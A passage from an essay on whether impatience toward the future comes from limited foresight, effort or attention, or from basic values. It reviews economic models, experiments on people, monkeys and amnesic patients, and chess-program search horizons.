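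Cora can also wait. Suppose that in ten years cracks will be easier to see and a survey will cost her only 4 utils, but the repairs then available will save her 7 utils on average instead of 10. Waiting leaves her 3 utils better off on average than never looking, though asking the neighbours now is better still. Delay is attractive when forecasts get cheaper faster than options disappear, but it may be the worst policy for a hearing loss that can't be reversed.

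Some agents look ahead in detail for a short time and make a rough assumption about everything after that. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models people who consider different possible interest rates one period ahead, depending on the state of the economy, but use a single forecast for every later period. They still value the later periods, whereas the forum defender thought agents typically value them at zero. Their detailed view moves forward as time passes, so they keep replanning and often depart from their earlier plans. An observer who thought they had foreseen everything would see this as a change in how much they cared about the future.

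### Patient agents with poor foresight

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson 2022) presents the best-known recent model of this kind. The paper revises a working paper (Gabaix and Laibson 2017) that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated without peer review.

They quote two earlier economists. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, an Austrian, wrote in 1890 that people either lack the power to imagine their future wants or are unwilling to make the effort. Their picture of those wants is therefore incomplete, especially for the distant ones, and some never come to mind. Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that our "telescopic faculty" is defective, argued that past pleasures shrink in the same way, apart from our tendency to forget unpleasant incidents. He took this as proof that we see distant pleasures as smaller than they are. It's not quite proof, because someone might see distant pleasures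 accurately and still care less about them, whether past or future.

Gabaix and Laibson make the idea exact. Their derivation goes like this:

1. The agent is perfectly patient, so a util counts the same whenever it arrives.
2. An event t periods away has a true value u, which she doesn't know. She imagines it and gets a value s = u + error. The errors average zero, so her imagination has no tendency to make things look better or worse than they are. Their variance, which is the average squared error, grows in proportion to the delay and equals N × t.
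3. She knows from experience that events of this kind have an average value m, and that their values vary around it with variance V.
4. She combines what she imagines with what she knows from experience, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the errors and the values both follow the normal bell curve, the correct weight on s is V / (V + N × t). Dividing through by V gives

D(t) = 1 / (1 + at), where a = N / V

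5. Her estimate is m + D(t) × (s − m). Since s is right on average, her average estimate is m + D(t) × (u − m). If m is zero, this is simply D(t) × u.

The last expression looks like discounted utility, although she gives every future util its full weight. If a is 0.1 per year, an event worth 10 utils seems to her to be worth 5 on average when it is ten years away and 2.5 when it is thirty years away.

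The agent is right to shrink her estimates toward the average. If I measure a stranger with an unreliable tape and get seven feet, I should guess that he is tall but under seven feet, because an error in the tape is more likely than a man of that height. The agent's predictions are similarly less reliable for more distant events, so she should shrink them more. Her estimates are right on average across all the events that look the same to her. They are too moderate only for events that an observer already knows to be unusually good or bad.

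The discount rate implied by D(t) falls with delay. With a at 0.1, it is 10% a year for immediate events, 5% for events ten years away and 2.5% at thirty years. This is hyperbolic discounting, the pattern shown by the man who wants one cookie today but will wait for two next week. The rate always falls with delay if the variance of the errors grows at a constant or slowing pace. The constant discount rate that Strotz and Koopmans studied would require the variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

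### Potholes and invitations

Their pothole example shows how much harm such an agent can come to. A driver sees a pothole in the distance and can swerve at a cost of 2 utils. Hitting it would cost her 4, but she doesn't know that. Potholes cost 1 util on average, with a variance of 1, and at this distance her errors have a variance of 9. The weight on what she sees is therefore 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and her average estimate is

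−1 + 0.1 × (−4 − (−1)) = −1.3

Since 1.3 is less than the 2 utils she would lose by swerving, she usually drives on and loses 4. She would swerve only if the loss from hitting the pothole looked greater than 11 utils, which with these numbers happens to about one driver in a hundred. Driving on is still the right policy given what she can see, because she would lose 2 utils each time if she swerved at every pothole, and she loses only 1 on average by hitting them.

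The driver cares about the next five seconds, since she swerves if a passenger who knows the road tells her that this is the deep one.

The pothole makes her seem too impatient, but the same reasoning can make a person too keen on the future. Suppose that invitations of a certain kind are worth 1 util on average, and that a is again 0.1 a year. Her average estimates for three invitations are:

| True value | Today | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 90 years |
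|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The best invitation loses value the further away it is, as it would for someone who discounts, while the mediocre one gains value. The bad one, which she would refuse today, looks worth accepting once it is more than ten years away. This resembles the familiar experience of cheerfully agreeing to give a talk next year and dreading it when the week comes.

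Pure discounting can't produce the last two rows. A person with a discount factor between 0 and 1 sees a later harm as a smaller harm, but never as a benefit. So the model closely resembles discounting only when the average value of the relevant events is near zero. Gabaix and Laibson give three reasons to expect an average near zero. Good and bad events are both common, even pleasant events use up time that people could have spent on something else, and people may judge events by comparison with what they expected. These reasons are plausible for choices in general, but not for every kind of choice. Most people expect holidays to be good, for instance, and would tend to overrate a distant holiday that will be dull.

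### Events in the very distant future

If the errors keep growing with delay, D(t) falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the average m. If m is zero, an agent choosing between a small reward now and a huge one in the extremely distant future will almost certainly take the small one, as she would if she gave the future no weight.

She still differs from an agent who gives the future no weight. If m is 5 utils, she will give up 3 utils today for an event of that kind in a thousand years, even though she can't tell a good one from a bad one. The other agent will give up nothing. She is indifferent between two such events because she sees no difference between them, though both matter to her.

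Even when m is zero, a forecast would reveal the difference. Suppose she can accept or refuse a very distant event whose value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10 utils. Without a forecast, accepting and refusing are equally good. With a perfect one, she would accept the good half of such events, which are worth about 8 utils each on average, and refuse the rest. The forecast is therefore worth about 4 utils to her and nothing to Dan.

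For an event thirty years away, with a at 0.1, the same forecast is worth only about 2 utils, because she already gets the other 2 from what she can imagine. Other things equal, a patient agent values a forecast more when she can foresee less on her own. Someone who loses interest in forecasts as the events get more distant, even when the forecasts are reliable and she could act on them, probably doesn't care much about those events.

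### Looking ahead as effort

So far the agent has had no control over her errors. Gabaix and Laibson also consider an agent who can foresee more by working harder, which connects their model to the rule about w, G and c. In this version, the value of a future event is the sum of many parts, and she has to imagine each part to know what it adds. If she imagines n of N parts, her as-if discount factor is n/N.

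For example, moving to another town might have 20 parts that matter, such as the schools, the damp and the neighbours. Suppose thinking through each part takes one step for every year of delay, and she can manage 60 steps. If the move is three years away, she can think through all 20 parts. If it is ten years away, she gets through 6, and her as-if discount factor is 0.3. At thirty years she gets through 2, and the factor is 0.1.

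If a person can choose how hard to think about future events, she may spend more or less effort on distant events than on near ones. Gabaix and Laibson show that she spends less on distant events when leaving out a few more parts of an event does only moderate harm. When the harm rises steeply as she leaves more out, she spends more effort on distant events but still sees less of them than of near ones. So a man might underestimate how much his pension will matter whether he thinks about it every night or never.

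In this version, Gabaix and Laibson allow the benefit of an accurate picture to fall with delay for an agent whose basic preferences give the future less weight. They have to set this benefit before they can calculate how many parts she should imagine. This bears directly on the priority claim, because the calculation produces her effort and accuracy but not how much the future matters to her.

### What an observer would conclude

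Suppose an economist observes many choices by patient agents with poor foresight. He knows the true value of every reward but wrongly believes that the agents know it too. Their choices vary because their errors vary, so he fits a standard statistical model in which people discount the future and choose with some random noise. Gabaix and Laibson call him the "confused social scientist" and prove that he will estimate exactly their D(t), scaled so that the present has weight 1. His model will also predict the choices perfectly, so he can't tell from his data that the agents don't discount at all.

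The agents even change their minds in the way hyperbolic discounters do. Suppose a is 0.1, the average is zero, and the agents must choose between 10 utils in twenty years and 15 utils in thirty. Their average estimates are about 3.3 and 3.8, so most choose the 15. Twenty years later, when the 10 utils are available immediately, they compare 10 with an average estimate of 7.5 for the 15, and most take the 10.

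The same reversal can come from a conflict between a person's present and future preferences. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) describes an agent with present bias, who gives every later util less weight than a present one but treats all later dates alike. Effort e takes e²/2 utils from her today and gives her e utils tomorrow. If later utils count 0.7, she chooses an effort of 0.7 today and wants to choose 1 tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, she chooses 0.7 again. If she understands this about herself, she will accept a way of forcing herself to work harder, provided the burden of using it is small enough.

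Agents who only lack foresight do not want to bind themselves. They expect to know more when the time comes and do not disagree with their later selves, so being bound would only stop them from using what they learn. An outsider who knew the true values might want to bind them to the 15 utils, but could achieve the same result by telling them the values.

Laibson observes that few people pay to restrict themselves. Website blockers and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand are among the few products people buy purely for that purpose. This fits the foresight model and others equally well. Present-biased people who don't realize that their preferences will change see no need to bind themselves, and people who discount at a constant rate have no such change to guard against.

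Gabaix and Laibson therefore suggest looking at how people change as they learn. Experience should make agents with poor foresight more patient without making them want to bind themselves. It shouldn't change a true discount rate, but it may teach present-biased people that they need help. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a fifty-year-old who finally realizes that he must delete the chess app from his iPad. They also cite considerable experimental evidence for the model, mostly showing that people and animals became more patient when they could foresee the future better.

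### Patience as a starting assumption

If this model is right, the forum defender was right about how agents behave. Limits on foresight alone can make a perfectly patient agent act as if the distant future hardly matters. But the model doesn't derive indifference to the distant future, because the agent gives all dates equal weight from start to finish.

The model would work as well with any other starting weight. Suppose she also has a pure discount factor of 0.95 a year. Over ten years this leaves 60% of a util's value, and poor foresight, with *a* at 0.1, halves that to 30%. If practice cuts *a* to 0.05, the figure rises to 40%, and with perfect foresight it reaches its maximum of 60%. Better foresight brings her behaviour closer to her basic values, whatever they are. If her discount factor is 0, better foresight doesn't change her behaviour.

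To separate the two causes, an observer must see her at several levels of foresight and estimate the discount factor that remains as her errors disappear. Gabaix and Laibson expect poor foresight to exist alongside ordinary discounting and present bias, so they don't claim that this remaining factor is always 1. They leave ordinary discounting and present bias out of the model to show what poor foresight does by itself.

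### When caring itself takes effort

A rival theory is harder to reconcile with the non-derivation claim, because in it the agent chooses the discount factor itself. Noor and Takeoka (2021), in *Optimal Discounting*, describe a person who has to imagine herself in the place of her future selves before she can care about them, and who finds this tiring. She picks the discount factor D for a later reward worth u utils that makes

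D × u − (effort of caring to degree D)

as large as possible. If the effort is 10 × D² utils, the best D is u/20. A reward of 4 utils then gets a factor of 0.2, a reward of 10 gets 0.5 and a reward of 20 gets 1. She is more patient about larger rewards because they repay the effort of caring about them.

*Constrained Optimal Discounting* (Noor and Takeoka 2026) adds a limit on the total effort a person can put into caring about future rewards. Suppose she can use only 2.5 utils of effort on any one plan. A single reward of 10 utils next year uses all of it and gets a discount factor of 0.5. If the plan also offers 10 utils the year after, and caring about that year is no harder, she has to divide her effort, and each reward gets a factor of only about 0.35. Next year's reward gets less weight only because another reward follows it. Noor and Takeoka argue that such a limit could also explain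 why people become more patient with age, since young people have to divide their effort over a longer future.

Gabaix and Laibson, like Noor and Takeoka, quote Pigou on our defective telescopic faculty, but the two pairs interpret the defect differently. Gabaix and Laibson's agent misjudges what the future holds. Noor and Takeoka specify that their agent faces no uncertainty, only a "difficulty in caring about the future" like that in self-control problems.

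This difference is a problem for the free-forecast test. A person who knows exactly what will happen to her at sixty, but can't bring herself to care, won't act on a forecast, because it adds nothing to what she knows. She would look just like Dan. To tell them apart, we would have to make caring easier, for instance by showing her a picture of herself as an old woman. But if she then started to save, it would be hard to know whether she had cared all along or the picture had made her care.

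The theory seems to contradict the non-derivation claim, since the agent's weight on the future results from a calculation about effort. Whether it does depends on who does the calculating. If the agent does it deliberately, she compares the effort with a reward already counted at its full value u, and she would have no reason to make any effort if later rewards were worth nothing to her at that stage. Noor and Takeoka acknowledge this by giving the current self a "normative desire" to connect with the well-being of future selves. That desire is her basic concern for the future. It exists before the calculation, and D measures how far she lives up to it.

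They also allow that the process may not be deliberate, and that her preferences may appear to her already adjusted. In that case D may be all the concern she has, and a limited resource has partly caused it. But she hasn't derived D from anything, so the narrower non-derivation claim still holds. The same choice of interpretation arises for Becker and Mulligan's *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997), which models a consumer who makes efforts to reduce her own discounting of future utility.

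Neither version of Noor and Takeoka's theory produces complete indifference, because both assume that the first small step towards caring takes almost no effort, so any later reward gets some weight. Without that assumption, if even the first step took 2 utils of effort for each unit of D, rewards worth less than 2 utils would get no weight. This is probably the closest a model of this kind can come to deriving indifference from limited resources, and the indifference would still end if the rewards grew enough or the effort fell enough.

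Wang (2025), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, replaces effort with attention. The agent has a fixed amount of it to divide among all the rewards in a sequence, and larger rewards attract more. She begins with a "default" discount factor d for each period, before she knows what the rewards are. The final weight on the reward in period t is

w(t) = d(t) × e^(u(t)/λ) / (the sum of the same expression over all periods)

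where λ measures how hard it is for her to shift her attention. Suppose she gets 3 utils today and 2 next year, with default factors of 1 and 0.9 and a λ of 2. Today's reward has a weight of about 0.65. If next year's reward rises to 6 utils, the weight on today's falls to about 0.20, because she is thinking about the larger one. Limited attention can therefore make people neglect the present as well as the future.

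The default factor multiplies everything else, so if it were zero, a later reward would have no weight, however large it was. Wang requires the default factor to be above zero. In most of the paper, it is an ordinary constant-rate discount factor, which attention then modifies.

In one part of the paper, though, the agent carries the weights from her last plan into the next one as her new defaults. She had planned to consume more next period than in any later one, so that period attracted extra attention, and when it arrives she consumes even more than she planned. With fixed defaults, she keeps almost exactly to her plan. In one simulation, she spreads 100 units over five periods, plans to consume 24.76 in the second and consumes 24.74. So a habit of attention can gradually lower the weight that a person starts from when she thinks about distant rewards, without giving her any reason to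 think they are worth less. That weight never reaches zero, because the weights in Wang's formula are always positive.

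## Experiments on people and animals

Experimenters can make it easier for people to look ahead by simplifying the calculations, giving them time to think or helping them picture a later date, and then measure how much less impatient they become. The impatience that disappears probably came from neglect or error, while the rest may reflect a basic value or a cause that nobody has removed yet. At most, these experiments can establish that some people see the later good clearly and still prefer a smaller, sooner one. They cannot show how much a person ought to care about the future.

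### Subtracting the effects of risk and age

The defender of resource limits first proposed checking whether a person's discounting changes with her risk of dying, but that shows only whether she is rational. Both sides of the forum exchange accepted a better test, which is to predict how someone without any time preference would discount, given her risks and her ageing, and to treat any departure from that curve as basic. Ageing matters because it changes what a good is worth when it arrives. The defender said he would much rather have his grandmother's inheritance now than years later, because he is younger and fitter now. That isn't a time preference, since he would enjoy the money less later.

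This method makes nearly everyone in laboratory experiments look fundamentally impatient. Suppose a healthy woman of thirty values $50 in a year the same as $35 now, which is a discount rate of 30%. If her chance of dying that year is one in a thousand, that risk explains a tenth of a percentage point. A year of ageing explains little more. The method would then count almost all of the 30% as a basic value, although she might be short of cash, distrust the experimenter or have misjudged what the later $50 is worth to her. The subtraction works only if the predicted curve includes every instrumental cause. Errors are the hardest to include, because there are no tables of a person's errors like those for death rates.

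### Impatience in tasks without a delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found a way to measure such errors separately. They gave 500 people two sets of 18 tasks in random order. In the delay tasks, people chose repeatedly between a later payment of $40 to $52 and smaller, earlier payments, to find the earlier sum they considered equally good. The waits ranged from about a week to seven years. In the other set, which the economists call "atemporal mirrors", any payment came straight away. People had to value a sum such as "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4%.

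Unlike the delay tasks, the mirrors have right answers. $50 becomes $48 after one shrinking, about $30.63 after 12, and about $1.62 after 84. Someone who chooses as if the sum were worth more or less than this can lose money, and a preference for being paid sooner can't explain her choice.

People undervalued sums with few shrinkings and overvalued sums with many. If each shrinking had been a month of delay, an economist would have called this hyperbolic discounting. The implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the delay tasks and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, in the mirrors. (The regression table in the same manuscript gives 5.76 and 5.14, or 89%.) These figures come only from the set each person saw first, so practice on one set cannot have affected the other. People who undervalued the mirrors also tended to undervalue delayed payments, with a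 correlation of 0.34.

In another experiment, 645 people made hypothetical choices about delayed money and said how sure they were of each valuation. They expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers and gave a different answer 60% of the time when a question was repeated. The discount rate fell with delay only a tenth as strongly in answers that were both certain and consistent as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the fall. The pattern also appeared when they compared the same person's more and less doubtful answers, which suggests that it isn't due only to other differences between confident and doubtful people.

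They also made the task harder for 302 people by writing either the dollar amounts or the dates as algebra, so that $40 became "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and by allowing only 25 seconds. Average doubt rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the hyperbolic pattern became stronger. Because the algebra and the time limit were introduced together, either could have been responsible. The results fit *The Fragility of Time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007), which found in four studies that people's choices responded too little to the length of a delay and that this response was easy to change.

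This error differs from the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where people imagine distant events badly, because people don't have to imagine anything to value a mirror. Instead, they seem to have difficulty combining a sum and a number of steps into one value. Enke and colleagues note that models based on poor foresight cannot explain the mirror results without some reinterpretation.

The experimenters had to supply a discount factor of 0.96 before any answer to a mirror could count as a mistake. With that factor, a calculator would remove all the errors in the mirrors, but in the delay tasks a person would first have to tell it her own. This is a small example of the priority claim, that caring about the future must be settled before deciding how to act.

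The errors did not make people indifferent to the distant future either. When a sum was shrunk 84 times, people valued it at more than it was worth. If the same thing happens with delays, someone who can't do the calculation will give next month less weight than her own discount factor justifies, but give a date seven years away more.

### What remains when people are sure

Enke and colleagues also fitted a standard formula to the choices of the 645 people. It reduces any payment that is not immediate by a fixed share, and then by a constant rate for each month of delay. Under the fitted formulas, $50 at various delays is worth the following sums today:

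| Delay | Answers given without doubt | Answers given with doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $42 | $35 |
| One year | $31 | $28 |
| Seven years | $4 | $7 |

People who were sure of their answers were more patient over a month and less patient over seven years. Besides an initial reduction of about 13%, they still discounted the future at about 28% a year, which makes almost anything thirty years away negligible.

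Treating this 28% as a basic value would be a mistake. People were told to assume the payment was certain, but someone with an overdraft still has good reason to want $50 now, and prices will probably be higher in seven years. Many economists doubt that choices about money measure time preference at all, because people can save and borrow.

To reduce this problem, Enke and colleagues gave another 500 people choices between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for a single week up to a year away. A quarter of them received a voucher they had chosen. Those who expressed no doubt discounted even more steeply, at about 42% a year. But people may be unable to use a voucher for a particular week next year because they are travelling or have moved, so caution could explain some of this discounting.

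A small part of the impatience does look like a real preference for the present. When both dates moved four or six months into the future, with the same gap between them, people's implied yearly discount rate fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. The corresponding change in the mirrors went the other way, and among the delay choices the effect was no larger when people were in doubt. This is the present bias of the agent in Laibson's example, who always plans to work harder tomorrow. Estimates based on the shape of the whole discount curve make this bias look much larger, but the same method also finds a present bias of 15% in the mirrors, where everything happens at once.

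### Monkeys that seem to discount by the second

Animals may also misunderstand the task. Pigeons and rats discount hyperbolically, which many experimenters have interpreted as impulsiveness. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) describes another explanation from the study of foraging, that animals try to get as much food as possible per unit of time.

Suppose a monkey can choose between 2 drops of juice after 1 second and 3 drops after 6 seconds, with a 4-second pause after each reward before the next choice. The small reward gives 2 drops every 5 seconds, or 0.4 drops per second, and the large one gives 3 drops every 10 seconds, or 0.3 drops per second. A monkey with no time preference should take the small reward. If the pause lasts 20 seconds, the rates are about 0.10 and 0.12, and the monkey should take the large reward. Dividing each reward by the total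 time has the same mathematical form as hyperbolic discounting, with 1 divided by the length of the pause in place of the discount rate.

Experimenters tried to rule out the foraging explanation by making every round equally long. The animal waits longer for the next round after a small, early reward, so it always gets more juice by choosing the large one. Namboodiri and colleagues report that animals often chose the small reward anyway, which seemed to refute the explanation.

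In 2013, Tommy Blanchard, John Pearson and Benjamin Hayden reported that monkeys greatly underestimate the wait after a reward. In the example, if each round lasts 20 seconds but the monkey notices only a quarter of the time after the juice, a round with the small reward seems to last 5.75 seconds and a round with the large one 9.5. The small reward therefore seems to give more juice per second (0.35 drops against 0.32). When the researchers made the later wait more noticeable, the monkeys chose the large reward more often.

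Blanchard and Hayden followed this up in 2015 by giving four rhesus monkeys an abstract choice task mixed with a foraging task. In the abstract task, the monkeys seemed to discount rewards by about 10% a second. At that rate, a reward a minute away would keep less than a five-hundredth of its value, and an animal would have little reason to travel for food. In the foraging task, a monkey could keep drinking from a source that gave less juice each time, or wait through a delay that simulated travel to a fresh one. The monkeys switched at close to the best times for getting juice, with very little sign of discounting. Their discount rates from the abstract task predicted their foraging poorly.

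Four monkeys is a small sample, although each monkey did both tasks. The result is a good reason to distrust discount rates from abstract tasks. It doesn't show that monkeys care about next month, since both tasks offered juice within seconds or minutes.

### Waiting an hour before choosing

Experimenters can also give people time to think without giving them new facts. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (*Waiting to Choose*, 2016) hired 122 people through an online labour market for about three hours' work, at $20 each. The workers divided tasks between two one-hour periods, and postponing tasks usually meant doing more of them in total. Some chose as soon as they heard the terms, while others had to wait an hour first.

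People who waited put 17% more tasks into the earlier period. The share of choices to do everything in the first period rose from 46% to 73%. Waiting an hour before hearing the terms made no significant difference, so waiting helped only when people could use the time to think about the terms.

Present bias, which leads people to plan to be good later, seems to explain only part of the effect of waiting. Imas and colleagues asked another group to choose immediately between two work periods that would begin an hour later, and this group showed only 40% of the effect. In a supervised laboratory version, where people could not talk to each other, those who waited put 14% more tasks into the earlier period. They did no better than the others on a surprise test of reflective thinking, so they had probably thought about this particular choice rather than become more careful in general.

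Imas and colleagues also gave customers of a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a coupon for one bag of flour. The coupon gained another bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags. When customers could use the coupon immediately, 25% took the single bag on the first possible day. When they had to wait a day before using it, 9% did. This is a weaker test of the effect of thinking, because using the coupon immediately saves a trip to the shop. A customer who has to return anyway may choose to wait longer for more flour. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule out every such explanation in the field.

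The online and laboratory results fit the idea that people care about their total workload but don't immediately see how to reduce it. They also fit Noor and Takeoka's theory, in which caring about one's later self takes effort. An hour of thought could improve a worker's estimate of how tired she will be, or make her care more about being tired. Imas and colleagues suggest that waiting improved people's decisions without changing their underlying discounting, but the choices alone can't establish this. Imas and colleagues also warn against applying discount rates from such short periods to long ones.

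Patient choices don't always require more thought. In *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, Reeck et al. (2017) led some people to compare options feature by feature, such as amount with amount and date with date, and others to consider each option as a whole. The people who compared features were more patient and made patient choices faster, although most participants said the manipulation hadn't affected them. This probably didn't change anyone's basic values, but greater patience doesn't prove that the choices were more accurate. Comparing features may just make people pay more attention to the money than to the wait.

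In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This resembles the machinist's response to the doctor's forecast, but the doctor only tells her what will happen to her hearing and leaves her to decide how much that matters. An expert who recommends patience has partly made that decision for her.

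### Larger rewards

People are usually more patient about large sums than about small ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, explain it by linking effort to the size of the reward in Gabaix and Laibson's model. The larger the reward, the more worthwhile it is to imagine it accurately. In the formula D(t) = 1 / (1 + at), this gives

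a = 1 / (b × size of reward)

where b measures how strongly her effort responds to what is at stake. If b is 1 and time is in months, *a* is 0.1 for a reward of $10 and 0.01 for a reward of $100. At a delay of ten months, the $10 seems worth $5 and the $100 seems worth about $91, though she has no time preference at all.

Noor and Takeoka's theory also predicts that people will be more patient about larger rewards. But if poor foresight is the cause, people should also choose less erratically when more is at stake, which allows a more specific test.

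In one of three data sets that Gershman and Bhui examined, 1,382 people named the immediate sum they considered equal to a later one, and some had to justify their answers. Having to justify their answers made people more patient and the answers less varied, mostly for small sums, as if people were already thinking hard about the large ones. But each person saw only one version of the task, so the variation may partly reflect real differences between people. In another data set, 1,284 people each made the same 27 choices, and the model in which people choose how hard to think fitted much better than the usual discounting formulas.

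The third set, from a new experiment with 221 people, gave a less favourable result. An ordinary hyperbolic formula with added terms for reward size fitted best, though not decisively. But a subtler prediction about how the spread of rewards affects erratic choices held.

A simpler explanation for part of the magnitude effect may be that people find it hard to work out the interest rate for waiting. The effect shrinks sharply when experimenters state the rate. This difficulty is closer to the errors people make in the mirrors than to poor imagination.

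### Picturing a later date

If people undervalue later rewards because they picture them badly, helping them picture the future should make them more patient. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel tested this in 2010 by offering people money now or more money on a later date. In some choices, a few words on the screen reminded them of something they had planned for around that date, such as a holiday in Paris. With these reminders, people chose the later money more often, and the effect was larger in those who pictured the events more vividly.

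Many later experiments found the same. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Sarah Rösch, Davide Stramaccia and Roland Benoit combined nearly fifty articles and found a medium-sized effect, which remained after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect was stronger when the imagined events were vivid and pleasant.

The foresight explanation doesn't easily explain why pleasant events work better. Accurate foresight should also help when the event on a date is unpleasant, and a reminder of Paris doesn't make $50 any easier to imagine. The reminder might give someone useful information, that she will need spending money there, or it might only make her feel good about the date.

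Brain scans provide indirect support. Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn’t Into the Future* (2022) describes work by the psychologist Sangil Lee and colleagues, who trained a program to recognize from brain activity how vividly people were imagining something. The further in the future a reward was, the less vividly people imagined it. This agrees with Gabaix and Laibson's assumption that distant events are harder to foresee. But the finding alone can't show whether the faint imagination or the lack of concern comes first, since someone who cared little about a distant reward might not bother to imagine it clearly, as the forum opponent would have expected.

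### People who cannot imagine their own future

The strongest evidence against the imagination theory comes from people with amnesia. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not remember events from his past or imagine events in his future. If people value later rewards only by picturing them, he should have cared about little except the present.

In 2012, Donna Kwan, Carl Craver, Shayna Rosenbaum and colleagues reported that K.C., a man with amnesia, gave less weight to later sums of money than to immediate ones, but that his discount rate was within the range of healthy people and his choices were about as consistent as theirs. He couldn't imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he had chosen a larger, later sum. The group later reported broadly similar results for a few other people with amnesia.

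These samples are very small, and healthy people differ so much in patience that K.C. could have become noticeably less patient after his accident and still be within the normal range. His case can show that imagining one's future isn't necessary for valuing later money, but not that imagining it makes no difference.

Two studies of amnesia also conflict directly. In 2015, Kwan and colleagues reported that reminders of personal future events could make people with amnesia more patient even when they were poor at imagining such events. In the same year, Daniela Palombo, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie found that imagining how they would spend a later reward made healthy people more patient, but not people with similar brain damage. The tasks differed and both groups of patients were small, so it isn't clear whether imagination or general knowledge produces the effect.

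The results with the mirrors suggest how K.C. could have made his choices. Someone choosing between $50 now and $100 in a year can compare the amounts and use what she knows about money and years, without picturing anything. K.C. still had this general knowledge. Imagining the future may therefore make people more patient in some choices without being the reason they care about later rewards at all.

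K.C.'s case counts against the forum defender's view that agents typically give no value to what they have not foreseen. He could foresee nothing of the day when the money would arrive, but he still gave it weight. He may only have kept a habit of preferring larger sums, though, without any concern for his later self. A better test would ask someone in his condition whether to accept a little discomfort today to prevent severe pain next month, because that choice doesn't involve comparing sums of money.

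## Short planning horizons in computer programs and evolved animals

Computer programs are easier to examine than people like K.C., because a programmer can see both a program's goal and how far ahead it searches. This is why the defender in the forum exchange relied heavily on chess programs.

### A pawn now and a queen later

No chess program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so a typical one looks ahead a fixed number of half-moves (single turns by one player). It tries each of its moves, then each reply, and so on up to that limit, and scores every position it reaches. It then works backwards, assuming that its opponent always chooses the line with the lowest score, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

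The simplest score counts pieces, with 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. Suppose the program's queen can take a pawn in a corner of the board, or the program can make a quiet move that wins and loses nothing. If the queen takes the pawn, this follows:

| Half-moves searched | What the last half-move is | Score for taking the pawn | Score for the quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queen takes the pawn | +1 | 0 |
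| 2 | The other player closes the queen's way out | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | The program moves, but nothing saves the queen | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | The other player takes the queen | −8 | 0 |

A program that searches three half-moves takes the pawn, and one that searches four makes the quiet move. The defender said that weak programs often fall for sacrifices like this and miss good sacrifices of their own, as if they valued short-term gains above long-term results. Faster computers search further and make these mistakes less often. He concluded that limited resources lead to discounting.

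His opponent replied that chess was a bad example because it involves no discounting. The goal is to win, and a win in fifty moves is as good as a win in five. The score a program gives to a position where its search stops should estimate how the rest of the game will go.

We can compare the weak program with a player who really does discount. This player collects chess pieces for their own sake, sees the whole line of play, and multiplies the value of each piece by D for every half-move of delay. Taking the pawn gains him 1 point now and loses him 9 points three half-moves later, so he takes it if 1 − 9 × D³ is above zero, which means D is below about 0.48. He then makes the same move as the weak program. But if both can search one more half-move, the program changes its move and the player doesn't, because he had already seen that he would lose the queen.

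### What the score leaves out

The opponent's point about the score is clearer if we change the score and keep the search short. Suppose a program gives 1 point for checkmating, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for every other position. Taking the pawn, making the quiet move and giving the queen away for nothing then all score 0, so the program plays at random until a checkmate comes within range of its search.

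Even a weak chess program that only counts pieces gives weight to what happens beyond its search. It tends to keep its queen, which is valuable only because it helps to win later. But a piece count is a poor estimate of what happens later, because it counts a queen that cannot escape the same as any other.

A better score might subtract 7 points for a queen that cannot escape. Searching only two half-moves, the program would then rate taking the pawn at 1 − 7 = −6 and make the quiet move instead. It would avoid a loss two half-moves past its planning horizon.

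The defender thought it would take a miracle to find a score that summed up everything beyond the search in a reasonable time. Chess programs have since come fairly close. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 10 million human games, using about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning after each possible move. The estimates came from Stockfish 16, a leading chess program. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without searching further. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

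The score can even capture features that last for the rest of the game. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold a draw by keeping its pieces in place. A search has to look very far ahead to confirm this. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds the only move leading to a fortress and correctly scores the position as a draw.

Search still makes chess programs stronger. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated only 2299 against other programs. In their tournament, Leela Chess Zero's position-scoring network was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with a search of 400 simulated lines. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the search-based Stockfish and Leela were rated 3652 and 3444 on a standard computer chess list in April 2026, and recent versions of Stockfish also use neural networks to score positions.

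Outside chess, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds an estimate of long-term value to a short plan for the same reason. In one test, an agent that planned nine steps ahead learned faster than one that planned five, but both ended up performing equally well. The opponent was therefore right that an agent short of computing power can use a rougher method that covers the whole future, and the defender was right that a bad estimate makes a program look short-sighted.

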